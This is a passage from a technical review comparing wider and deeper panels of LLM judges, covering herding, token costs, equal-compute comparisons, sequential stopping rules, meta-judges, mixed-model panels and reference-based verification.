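Imitation can produce more extreme groups. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) contrasts averaging models with older models of imitation, such as the voter model, in which people copy one another's positions. Imitators can all end up holding a position that only some of them held at first.

Herding does not lower a panel's accuracy if every judge joins the majority, but random copying can. Suppose five of seven judges are right, and each then copies the verdict of a randomly chosen member of the panel, possibly itself. The new majority is wrong about 11 percent of the time. A panel with only two correct judges becomes right equally often, but a good panel's majority is right more often than wrong to begin with, so random copying spoils more verdicts than it corrects.

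Copying of this kind should do harm from the second layer on, so it can't explain a peak at two layers by itself. The first exchange must also help, for example by letting one judge point out a mistake that the others missed. By the third layer, most of the useful observations have already spread, but the copying continues.

### Longer prompts

Chan and colleagues blamed growing prompts for the lack of improvement in longer discussions, but WideDeep's third-layer prompts should be about as long as its second-layer ones.

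Errors can also build up without longer prompts. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), agents updated a small record over 12 steps, with their context reset after each step. A chain of single agents had about 1.7 times as much total error as arrangements that combined the work of four agents at each step. Parks and Alharthi attribute the difference to small mistakes, which pass down the chain but partly cancel when several agents contribute. The experiment used one small model, and the agents carried out successive calculations rather than judging the same item again, so it shows only that errors can accumulate without longer prompts.

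### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about a third layer:

| Explanation | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing the best depth | The loss disappears on new items | Compare the same panels on a large new set of labelled items |
| Averaging | Scores move closer together, but their mean stays the same | Record every judge's scores in every layer |
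| Pull towards the model's default | The mean keeps moving after judges agree, and solo judges drift the same way | Run a solo reference for the same number of layers |
| Herding | Judges switch to the majority's verdict even when its reasons are no better | Vary the reported majority while keeping the reasons fixed |
| Longer prompts | Accuracy falls even when the extra text is irrelevant | Replace the evaluations with neutral text of the same length |

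The test for luck should come first, because the loss may not be real, in which case the other four explanations would be unnecessary. The herding experiment should include cases where the majority is wrong as well as cases where it is right, since judges that switch only to correct verdicts may be recognising good answers rather than following the majority.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the third layer raised the single judge's score but lowered the scores of the two widest panels. This slightly favours herding over a pull towards the model's default, because herding requires other judges to follow, while the pull should affect a single judge too. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

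## Width and depth compared at equal cost

A third layer may make verdicts more accurate, but spending the same money another way might improve them more. Most experiments on depth add layers while keeping the number of judges per layer fixed, so the deeper panel also makes more calls. If two layers of four judges beat one layer of four, the deeper panel has made eight calls instead of four, and the extra calls alone could explain the gain. A fairer test would compare it with one layer of eight judges.

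### What a layer costs

Language models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose a panel has n judges and L layers, the question, answers and instructions take up b tokens, and each evaluation takes up e tokens. The panel makes nL calls, and every call includes the item. After the first layer, each of the n judges also reads n evaluations. The total input in tokens is therefore

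nLb + n²(L − 1)e

With four judges in each of three layers, 1,000 tokens per item and 200 per evaluation, the stack reads 12,000 + 6,400 = 18,400 tokens. Twelve separate judges would make the same number of calls but read only 12,000 tokens.

Both arrangements produce 2,400 tokens of evaluations, and output usually costs more per token than input. If output costs five times as much, the three-layer panel costs as much as 15 separate judges. Comparing panels by number of calls therefore slightly favours depth.

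Because of the squared term, panels that are both wide and deep read many tokens. Eight judges in three layers would read 49,600 tokens, more than half of them from other judges' evaluations. The formula fits systems like WideDeep, where judges read evaluations only from the previous layer. If they read evaluations from every earlier layer, L − 1 becomes L(L − 1)/2, and the four-judge panel reads 21,600 tokens instead of 18,400.

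Adding layers also lengthens the wait. Separate judges can work simultaneously, so the wait is only as long as the slowest call, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) points out for parallel sampling in general. A second layer can't start until the first has finished, so the waits add up. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), three models answered school maths problems, and one round took 10 seconds on average while five rounds took 42.

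### The 2023 results at equal numbers of calls

Zhang and colleagues' 300-item experiment includes four pairs of panels that made equal numbers of calls, leaving aside the call that proposes the roles.

| Calls | Wider panel | Correct items | Deeper panel | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 judges, 1 layer | 190 | 1 judge, 2 layers | 190 |
| 3 | 3 judges, 1 layer | 189 | 1 judge, 3 layers | 196 |
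| 4 | 4 judges, 1 layer | 188 | 2 judges, 2 layers | 192 |
| 6 | 3 judges, 2 layers | 193 | 2 judges, 3 layers | 192 |

The deeper panel did better twice, the wider panel once, and they tied once. The largest difference, seven items, would be statistically significant only if no more than about a dozen verdicts changed between right and wrong from one panel to the other. The results are too noisy to favour either arrangement, and they don't show that width beats depth at small budgets. The best deep panel was a single judge rereading its own work, so its lead is not evidence about the effect of discussion.

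Zhang and colleagues compared two-layer WideDeep panels with FairEval at equal numbers of calls. FairEval repeats one judging prompt and averages the scores. When the number of calls was odd, they gave WideDeep's second layer one judge fewer than the first. WideDeep was more accurate at almost every number of calls and kept improving as calls were added, while FairEval's accuracy peaked at five calls and then declined.

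WideDeep's judges also had different roles, so comparing it with a one-layer panel that has the same roles would be a better test of depth. The table has one such comparison, at four calls, in which the second layer's advantage was four items.

### More votes or longer evaluations

Later studies of judges have tested extra votes, discussion and longer reasoning, but most did not hold compute fixed. Some of their results are still informative because the option that used more compute did no better.

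*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of whether an answer was correct, given a reference solution. Each set-up produced 64,824 verdicts, so even small differences are fairly reliable. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55 percent of the time. The best of ten three-judge votes was right 89.61 percent of the time, which is about 39 more correct verdicts for three times as many calls.

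They also tested seven panels of three judges that gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Such a discussion takes 3 to 18 calls. Every panel used more calls than its strongest member alone and was less accurate, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. These results don't show whether discussion is better than voting, because the two were tested with different judges. In the panels made up of copies of one model, some copies also ran with more randomness than the single judge, which may explain part of those panels' lower accuracy.

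Longer reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning made 8 of the 13 judges less accurate on maths but made 8 of them more accurate on general reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4 to 94.6 percent.

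The maths result may partly reflect the prompts. The quick prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, and the researchers scored verdicts on the same basis. A judge that reasoned at length might reject a correct answer because of a flawed step, and this would count as an error.

Laddha and colleagues estimate that quick verdicts are nearly 800 times cheaper than long ones, but their estimate leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and assumes that the long verdict uses its whole allowance. With a 1,000-token prompt and output priced at five times input, quick verdicts are at most about 40 times cheaper. Many quick votes could still be bought for the price of one long verdict, though the three-judge results suggest that the extra votes would add little.

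#### Repeated votes and unequal partners

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes from one judge added little accuracy. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The correlation between errors in repeated runs was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges, so five votes were worth barely more than one.

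When Qwen3-4B exchanged rebuttals with a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, the accuracy of the final decision was 89.7 percent, 24 points higher than in the first round. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0 percent, so the pair needed several calls to reach about the same accuracy as one call to the better judge. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of the strongest judges, gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

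Even those gains are uncertain. If the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Yang and colleagues did not log how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from judges giving a readable verdict in a later round.

#### Reward models that reason

Generative reward models are similar to judges because they write out an evaluation before they score an answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares such models with versions trained on the same data to answer immediately. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.8 points, from 90.4 to 91.2 percent. Voting over 16 runs raised it to 91.9 percent, so the 15 extra runs added about as much accuracy as reasoning did in a single run.

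That small average gain from reasoning combines a large gain on some tasks with losses on others. Accuracy rose from 90.9 to 98.3 percent on reasoning tasks but fell from 85.1 to 81.1 percent on difficult chat comparisons. Allowing the model to think longer also improved its overall accuracy, but the paper does not compare longer thinking with extra votes at the same budget.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a DeepSeek reward model that adds up the scores from parallel runs, with a second trained model selecting which half of the runs to count. With 32 runs, this selection raised accuracy on three sets of verifiable questions from 63.6 to 65.0 percent, according to figures in *Reward Reasoning Model*. Choosing among evaluations may therefore help more than collecting more of them, although the selecting model requires additional computation.

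### Indirect evidence from solving and translating

Researchers have compared parallel and sequential computation more strictly on tasks other than judging, with conflicting results. Two studies favour parallel attempts:

- In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models with a budget of 16,000 tokens were about 22 percent more accurate when they split it among parallel attempts than when prompts told them to keep thinking.
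- Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, had models revise their solutions to competition maths problems up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, parallel attempts were more likely to include a right answer. Revision corrected fewer than 10 percent of wrong answers, and two of the models spoiled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

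Other studies favour sequential work:

- *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeated refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6 percent of set-ups with matched computation.
- *L1* (2025), which trained models to control the length of their reasoning, found that parallel voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens.
- In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a vote with a matched number of tokens fell far short of step-by-step reasoning on long tasks in which a model had to carry out many steps.

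Some problems cannot be split into short independent attempts. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that for certain problems about whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning can accomplish as much as exponentially many short ones. A chain that stops before the end of the path can only produce a guess, and combining guesses does not reveal the path. A judge checking a long proof may face a similar problem.

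The results conflict partly because they involve different kinds of sequential work. Reasoning longer before answering is different from revising a finished answer, and a second layer of judges is more like revision. But *The Sequential Edge* also tested revision and found it superior, so this distinction doesn't fully explain the conflict. In these experiments, the model never receives other judges' observations, though access to them is the main potential benefit of a second layer.

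Translation is closer to judging because quality in both is partly a matter of taste. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared sampling separate translations with repeatedly asking for "a better version", using an automatic quality score to choose the best translation. Asking repeatedly did better with few attempts. With 30 attempts, human annotators found the translations it produced more fluent but less accurate than those sampled separately. When the model was asked repeatedly without automatic selection, quality improved for the first two or three rounds and levelled off after about five. Showing the model only its latest translation, instead of all of them, improved the results.

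#### When another round stops paying

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, use one formula for both kinds of computation. If each attempt or revision succeeds with probability p, and F is the highest performance the model can reach, performance after N attempts is

F × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

and the next attempt adds Fp(1 − p)ᴺ. With F = 0.8 and p = 0.3, the first attempt adds 24 percentage points, the second 17 and the tenth about one.

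The formula counts a parallel set as successful if any attempt is right, whereas a panel still has to choose a verdict. It also assumes that a model never loses a right answer once it has found one. Judges do abandon correct verdicts, so the formula overstates the benefit of depth. Suppose instead that each layer corrects a share p of wrong verdicts and overturns a share q of right ones. Accuracy then rises only while it is below p/(p + q). If p is 10 percent and q is 5 percent, that limit is 67 percent. A panel that starts at 70 percent gets slightly worse, even though the layer corrects wrong verdicts at twice the rate it overturns right ones.

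### Spending rounds only where they may help

A panel can skip some calls without changing any verdict. When three judges vote on a two-way choice, the third cannot affect the result if the first two agree. If the first two agree on 80 percent of items, calling the third only when they disagree takes an average of 2.2 calls per item instead of 3. However, *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) notes that rules of this type largely rely on sampling in sequence, which is slower than making the calls in parallel.

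Similarly, a panel can skip the second layer when the judges in the first all agree. About 40 percent of Shu's seven-judge panels were unanimous at the start. Skipping the second layer for them would have reduced the average number of calls per panel from 14 to about 11, but it would also have left their mistakes uncorrected.

Morandi uses a more elaborate rule, a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a separate model rates how closely the agents agree, from 0 to 1. The program then asks how much more likely that score would be if the discussion had reached a useful agreement than if it had not. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

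Λ = Σ log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

where s is the score in each round, f₁ describes the scores expected after useful agreement and f₀ those expected otherwise. The discussion stops with an answer if Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α), and stops as unresolved if Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the permitted chance of wrongly declaring useful agreement, and β the permitted chance of wrongly giving up.

With both set at 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. Under one pair of curves Morandi uses as an illustration, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71, so the discussion stops at once. A score of 0.70 adds only 2.14, so the discussion goes another round. A second 0.70 brings the total to 4.29 and ends the discussion.

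The error limits hold only if the two curves are correct, the scores are independent from round to round, and the discussion has no maximum length. Scores in real discussions are not independent, because agents remember earlier rounds. In simulations with a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores, the error rates rose only modestly, to about 7 percent. Getting the curves right is harder. For each task, Morandi used discussions of 40 questions with known answers, fitting f₀ to the discussions that ended in a wrong answer and f₁ to those that ended in a right one. If errors were as rare there as in the main test, f₀ was fitted to only a few discussions.

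Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 200 questions each from GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

| Procedure | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after one round | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test, up to eight rounds | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 32 |

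On GSM8K, the test used 73 percent fewer calls than five fixed rounds. But it nearly always stopped after the first round, so it amounted to a one-round vote with an added call to measure agreement. The plain vote used fewer calls and was at least as accurate. The differences in accuracy are all small enough to be due to chance.

On MMLU, the agreement score was about equally high for right and wrong answers. As a result, the test let 99.5 percent of discussions run to the limit. Morandi regards this as a useful warning that the score carries no information. But a user could learn this from the 40 calibration questions and then hold a single vote instead of running eight rounds.

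Hu and colleagues' rule sets one stopping point for a whole dataset, while Morandi's can stop early on easy items and continue on hard ones. That could suit judging, but Morandi has only simulated its use there. In the JudgeBench simulation, Morandi's rule needed an average of 2.49 rounds instead of five. Morandi chose the score curves to produce roughly the planned number of rounds, so the saving is assumed and still needs testing with real judges.

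## Arrangements in which a later layer adds information

A later layer is most likely to help when it adds something the first layer lacked. Weighting votes by confidence and using prompts that delay convergence only make better use of information the judges already have. A layer can add more if it brings in a reviewer that has not already given a verdict, a different model, outside evidence or a narrower task. But such layers often also use a stronger model or extra calls, and either could explain a gain.

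### A reviewer with no verdict to defend

The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a meta-judge as an auditor of other judges' work. Unlike a second-layer judge in WideDeep, which may defend its own earlier evaluation, a meta-judge has not made one.

*Judging with Many Minds* compares meta-judges with debate. In the debate, one model evaluated two answers, and a critic, encouraged to reach a different judgement, attacked its evaluation. The first model could then revise its scores, and this continued for three rounds. In the meta-judge arrangement, two to four models evaluated the answers separately, and a meta-judge either selected the best evaluation or wrote its own conclusion. The tests used four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set based on user feedback.

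They tested for four biases by changing the prompt and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. For position bias they swapped the order of the answers, for verbosity bias they lengthened one answer, and for bandwagon bias they added a claim that most people preferred one answer. For what they call chain-of-thought bias, they told the judges to reason step by step first. The table shows the average change in consistency compared with a single judge, in percentage points, using the midpoints of the published intervals.

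| Bias | After the first debate exchange | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Verbosity | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Bandwagon | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | −11.1 | −2.0 |

The second and third rounds of debate changed little. Larger models could also get worse through debate. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, its position consistency fell from 82 to 72 percent. Meta-judges did better with more evaluations to read. When GPT-4o-mini read four evaluations and wrote its own conclusion, its position consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 79 to 85 percent. Across all the tests, though, writing a conclusion was only 0.4 points better than selecting an evaluation, a difference that could be chance.

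The debate figures may partly reflect instability rather than bias. The largest fall followed the request to reason first, which favours neither answer. The researchers set the models' randomness close to zero but do not report repeating a debate with an unchanged prompt, so small differences could have grown over a longer exchange. A critic told to disagree may also unsettle sound verdicts. Consistency does not show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent.

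Extra calls might explain the meta-judges' resistance, but a stronger model does not, because the baseline was the same model judging alone. A meta-judge with four evaluations takes five calls, and the study does not compare it with a simple vote over those four evaluations. The study also does not isolate the benefit of having no earlier verdict, because the critic's instructions differed too.

#### A critic without position bias

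The researchers then added an agent that used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers cannot affect the output. As a critic, this agent argues for the same answer in both orders, which should draw the judge towards one verdict. GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench was 79 percent alone. After three rounds, it was 83 percent with the PINE critic and 65 percent with a copy of itself as critic. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less from the PINE critic, rising from 81 to 82 percent on MT-Bench and falling from 82 to 79 percent on CALM-Alignment.

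The same agent, PINE, made little difference when it supplied one of the evaluations for a meta-judge. Meta-judges selected its evaluation less often than they would have by chance. It ran on an older model, Qwen 1.5, whose explanations may have been less convincing. Designers who know that one judge lacks a particular bias may do better to give its verdict extra weight themselves than to rely on a meta-judge to select it.

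### Different models

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform and mixed groups of three small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Its seven benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge, not judging.

To measure how similar the agents' outputs were, they used an embedding model to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of full responses. This is 1 for texts that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They arranged the similarities in a table, divided it by the number of responses, and computed

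K* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

and the λ's are the eigenvalues of the table. K* runs from 1, when all responses are alike, up to the number of responses. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so K* is 1.22. The next table gives the results for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Group | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
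| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, one prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Varying only the agents' personas made their responses more diverse but barely improved accuracy. Using different models improved accuracy with less visible variety. K* is therefore a poor substitute for error correlation, because it can be high when agents word the same mistake differently.

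Averaged over the benchmarks, a vote between two agents with different models and personas was right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for sixteen uniform agents. Extra calls cannot explain the difference, but the choice of model might, because the uniform figure is an average over all three models. On formal logic, Yang and colleagues also compared mixed groups with the best single model. The mixed groups led by up to 14 points, but that was in debate, where the single-model groups did badly. In plain votes with personas, the mixed groups led the best single-model groups by at most 4 points and trailed them at two of the five group sizes.

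The mixed groups also did not clearly benefit from depth. In the results for individual benchmarks, they were on average 3 to 5 points more accurate when they voted once than after four rounds of debate, although the two were about level in the paper's summary figures. Carro and colleagues found that deliberation improved the accuracy of mixed panels, but their members also had different personas. The evidence for mixing models applies mainly to the first layer.

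It is also uncertain how much independence a mixture adds. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), another study of reasoning tasks, reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the Kish formula, three judges with those correlations are equivalent to 1.27, 1.47 and 1.55 independent judges, respectively. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after controlling for ability. On judging tasks, the mixed panels of Kohli and Laddha and colleagues barely beat the best single judge, if at all.

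In pairwise judging, a panel balanced across model families also reduces the influence of any one family's preference, even if the judges' errors remain correlated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a preference linked to model family in all four families it covers, so the make-up of a panel can change which answer wins.

### Evidence that the first layer did not have

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether an outside source could correct errors that all the judges share. Three small models accepted or rejected short claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the researchers had made the rest false by changing a number or a name. All three judges accepted a claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. When given a reference with the correct date, July 12, all three rejected it.

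JuryProbe first uses a labelled sample of false claims to measure how far the panel's agreement can mislead. It calculates the judges' error correlation and a "lift",

lift = q / (p₁p₂p₃)

where q is the share of false claims that all three judges accept and the p's are the shares that each accepts. Independent judges would have a lift of about 1. On false claims that GPT-4o could detect, the lift was 3.1 for changed numbers and 18.1 for changed names. If the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and chance is an unlikely explanation, the same judges reconsider every claim that the majority accepted, now with a reference. Rejected claims stay rejected.

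The table gives results per 300 claims, with changed numbers first and changed names second.

| Procedure | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without references | 42.7% / 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 0 / 0 |
| References only when judges disagree | 20.1% / 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% | 420 / 306 |
| JuryProbe | 0% / 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 454 / 341 |
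| References for every claim | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 900 / 900 |

Checking only disagreements left every unanimous error in place. JuryProbe removed these errors but could not recover true claims that the first layer had rejected. Its first layer needs 900 calls, so it makes more calls in total than giving the judges references from the start. However, it needs references for only about 151 or 114 claims instead of 300. Zhou and Lin consider references the main expense, since the calls cost almost nothing.

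Based on the rates in the table, skipping the first layer and checking every claim is better than using JuryProbe unless a reference costs more than about 0.42 times the value of accepting a true claim, or 0.29 times for changed names. The paper gives these two thresholds but reverses the direction, saying that the cost must be below them for JuryProbe to be the better choice.

That task was easy because the references directly contradicted the changed claims. A harder test used 190 true and 190 false scientific claims, with published abstracts as references. Adding the references reduced the number of false claims the small panel accepted from 40 to 3, but also reduced the number of true claims it accepted from 113 to 96. Using larger models did not remove the need for references. A panel of models with up to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 false claims without references and 2 with them.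 When a simple keyword search supplied the references, the small panel accepted only 4 false claims, but also only 62 true ones.

Both layers use the same judges, so the gain does not come from a stronger second model. Extra calls alone do not explain it either, because giving references for the same number of randomly chosen claims still left 21.2 and 7.4 percent of false claims accepted. The experiment did not include a second judgment without a reference, which would show how much of the gain came from judging again. References can also increase errors. On claims that contradicted themselves, always supplying a reference raised the false acceptance rate from 1.3 to 13.8 percent, perhaps because the judges checked the claim against the source and overlooked its internal logic.

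*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for pairwise judging that chooses from web search, code execution and a maths checker, then decides with the results in its prompt. If no tool suits the answers, it returns an ordinary judge's verdict. On pairs of long factual answers, the system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63 to 81 percent when the original judge had a simple prompt. Improving this first layer with a detailed prompt, which had the judge write its own answer first, achieved most of this gain without tools. The judge then reached 78 percent, and adding tools raised this only to 80.

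### A divided task

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) divides evaluation among courtroom roles. Each advocate argues for one answer, a judge scores the arguments and gives feedback, and five jurors with different personas read the anonymised transcript and vote separately. The one-round version has three advocates per answer. The longer version has one, and the advocates respond to the feedback and to each other for up to five rounds. It stops early if the gap between the scores stabilises or the token budget runs out.

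| Method on MT-Bench | Accuracy | Tokens per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The longer version used about 50 percent more tokens and scored 1.2 points higher. Fifty-eight percent of its debates stopped by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after they had settled changed only 6 percent of verdicts. Most of D3's advantage therefore did not come from repeated rounds.

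GPT-4-Turbo played every role in D3 and was also the single judge, so a stronger model cannot explain D3's higher score. Extra votes are harder to rule out as the cause. In a test of D3's components, one juror without a persona scored 72.5 percent, the same as the single judge. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3 percent, and adding personas raised this to 85.1. Either reading the debate did not help the lone juror, or Harrasse and colleagues reused the single judge's result, in which case the test does not measure the debate's effect. They did not test five jurors with personas but no debate.

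The component figures are also hard to reconcile. With two possible verdicts, a majority of five can exceed its average member's accuracy by at most two thirds of the rate at which two members disagree. Jurors with personas disagreed on 10.5 percent of votes, which limits the gain to 7 points, but the reported gain over a lone juror with a persona is 10.3 points. The lone jurors may have worked under different conditions. With Llama 3 70B in every role, one-round D3 scored 73.9 percent on 100 questions, compared with 73.1 for ChatEval and 68.3 for a single judge, so D3's large advantage over ChatEval did not appear with that model.

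#### Finding an error and checking it

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for dividing the work. Its system, OSVerify, judges whether long mathematical solutions are valid. A proposer splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. A validator then has a narrower task. It takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution.

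The system rejects a solution if the validator confirms even one proposed error, so a judge that finds a real mistake can't be outvoted by judges that miss it, as it could be in a majority vote. But false alarms can also cause the system to reject valid solutions. If a valid solution attracts ten proposed errors and the validator has an independent 2 percent chance of confirming each, the system rejects the solution 18 percent of the time.

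Nie and colleagues measured how many invalid solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting no more than 5 percent of valid ones.

| Model and benchmark | Repeated votes | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, H2V | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Putnam100 | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, H2V | 82.9% | 85.7% |
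| GPT-5-mini, FirstProof-Eval | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The same model served as proposer, validator and voter. The benefit of more votes levelled off in a test with gpt-oss-120b, so a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap. If one solution in ten is valid and 5 percent of valid ones are lost, the figures in the first row imply that experts would read about 3.8 solutions for each valid one they keep, down from 6.8 with voting. The method suits mathematics because a single error can make a solution invalid. It is less useful when two answers differ mainly in style.

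### A worked design for comparing two answers

Suppose a user asks when *Pacific Rim* came out. Answer A gives July 12, 2013 in one line. Answer B gives July 14 in a polished paragraph about the film. The following design combines the better-supported features of these systems, though nobody has tested the combination.

1. Three judges from different model families compare the answers separately, each in both orders. The program records every verdict and reason before any judge receives new material. A judge whose choice changes with the order counts as undecided.
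2. The program adds a second layer only if it can name a new source of information. This may be a reference, the result of running code, or a specific fault that one judge has found and the others can check. Disagreement alone does not qualify, and unanimity does not prevent a check.
3. The same judges compare the answers again with the new material. Their prompts leave out all earlier verdicts, including their own, so that they have no majority to follow and no position to defend.
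4. The final vote counts each judge once per layer. If the total is tied, the second layer decides.

In this example, all three judges first choose B. The answers give different dates, so the program looks up the release date, and all three judges then choose A. The total is 3–3, and the second layer's verdict breaks the tie in favour of A. If one judge had stayed with B, B would have won 4–2. Keeping the first verdicts, which also helped in WideDeep, protects the panel from a weak reversal but can also block a correct one. If the source is highly reliable, the second layer's votes should count double.

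Each layer takes six calls per item. If 30 percent of items qualify for the second layer, the average is 7.8 calls plus searches, compared with 12 calls if every item gets both layers. If most items qualify and references are cheap, it makes more sense to supply the references in the first layer and omit the second.

A user should first try the design on labelled items, running the second layer both with and without the new material. The difference between the two runs shows how much the new material adds beyond a second look. The user should also compare the whole design with the best single judge and with a one-layer vote of equal cost. If two versions differ in correctness on 20 percent of items, then by Kotawala's formula it takes about 160 items to detect a gain of ten points and about 3,900 to detect a gain of two.
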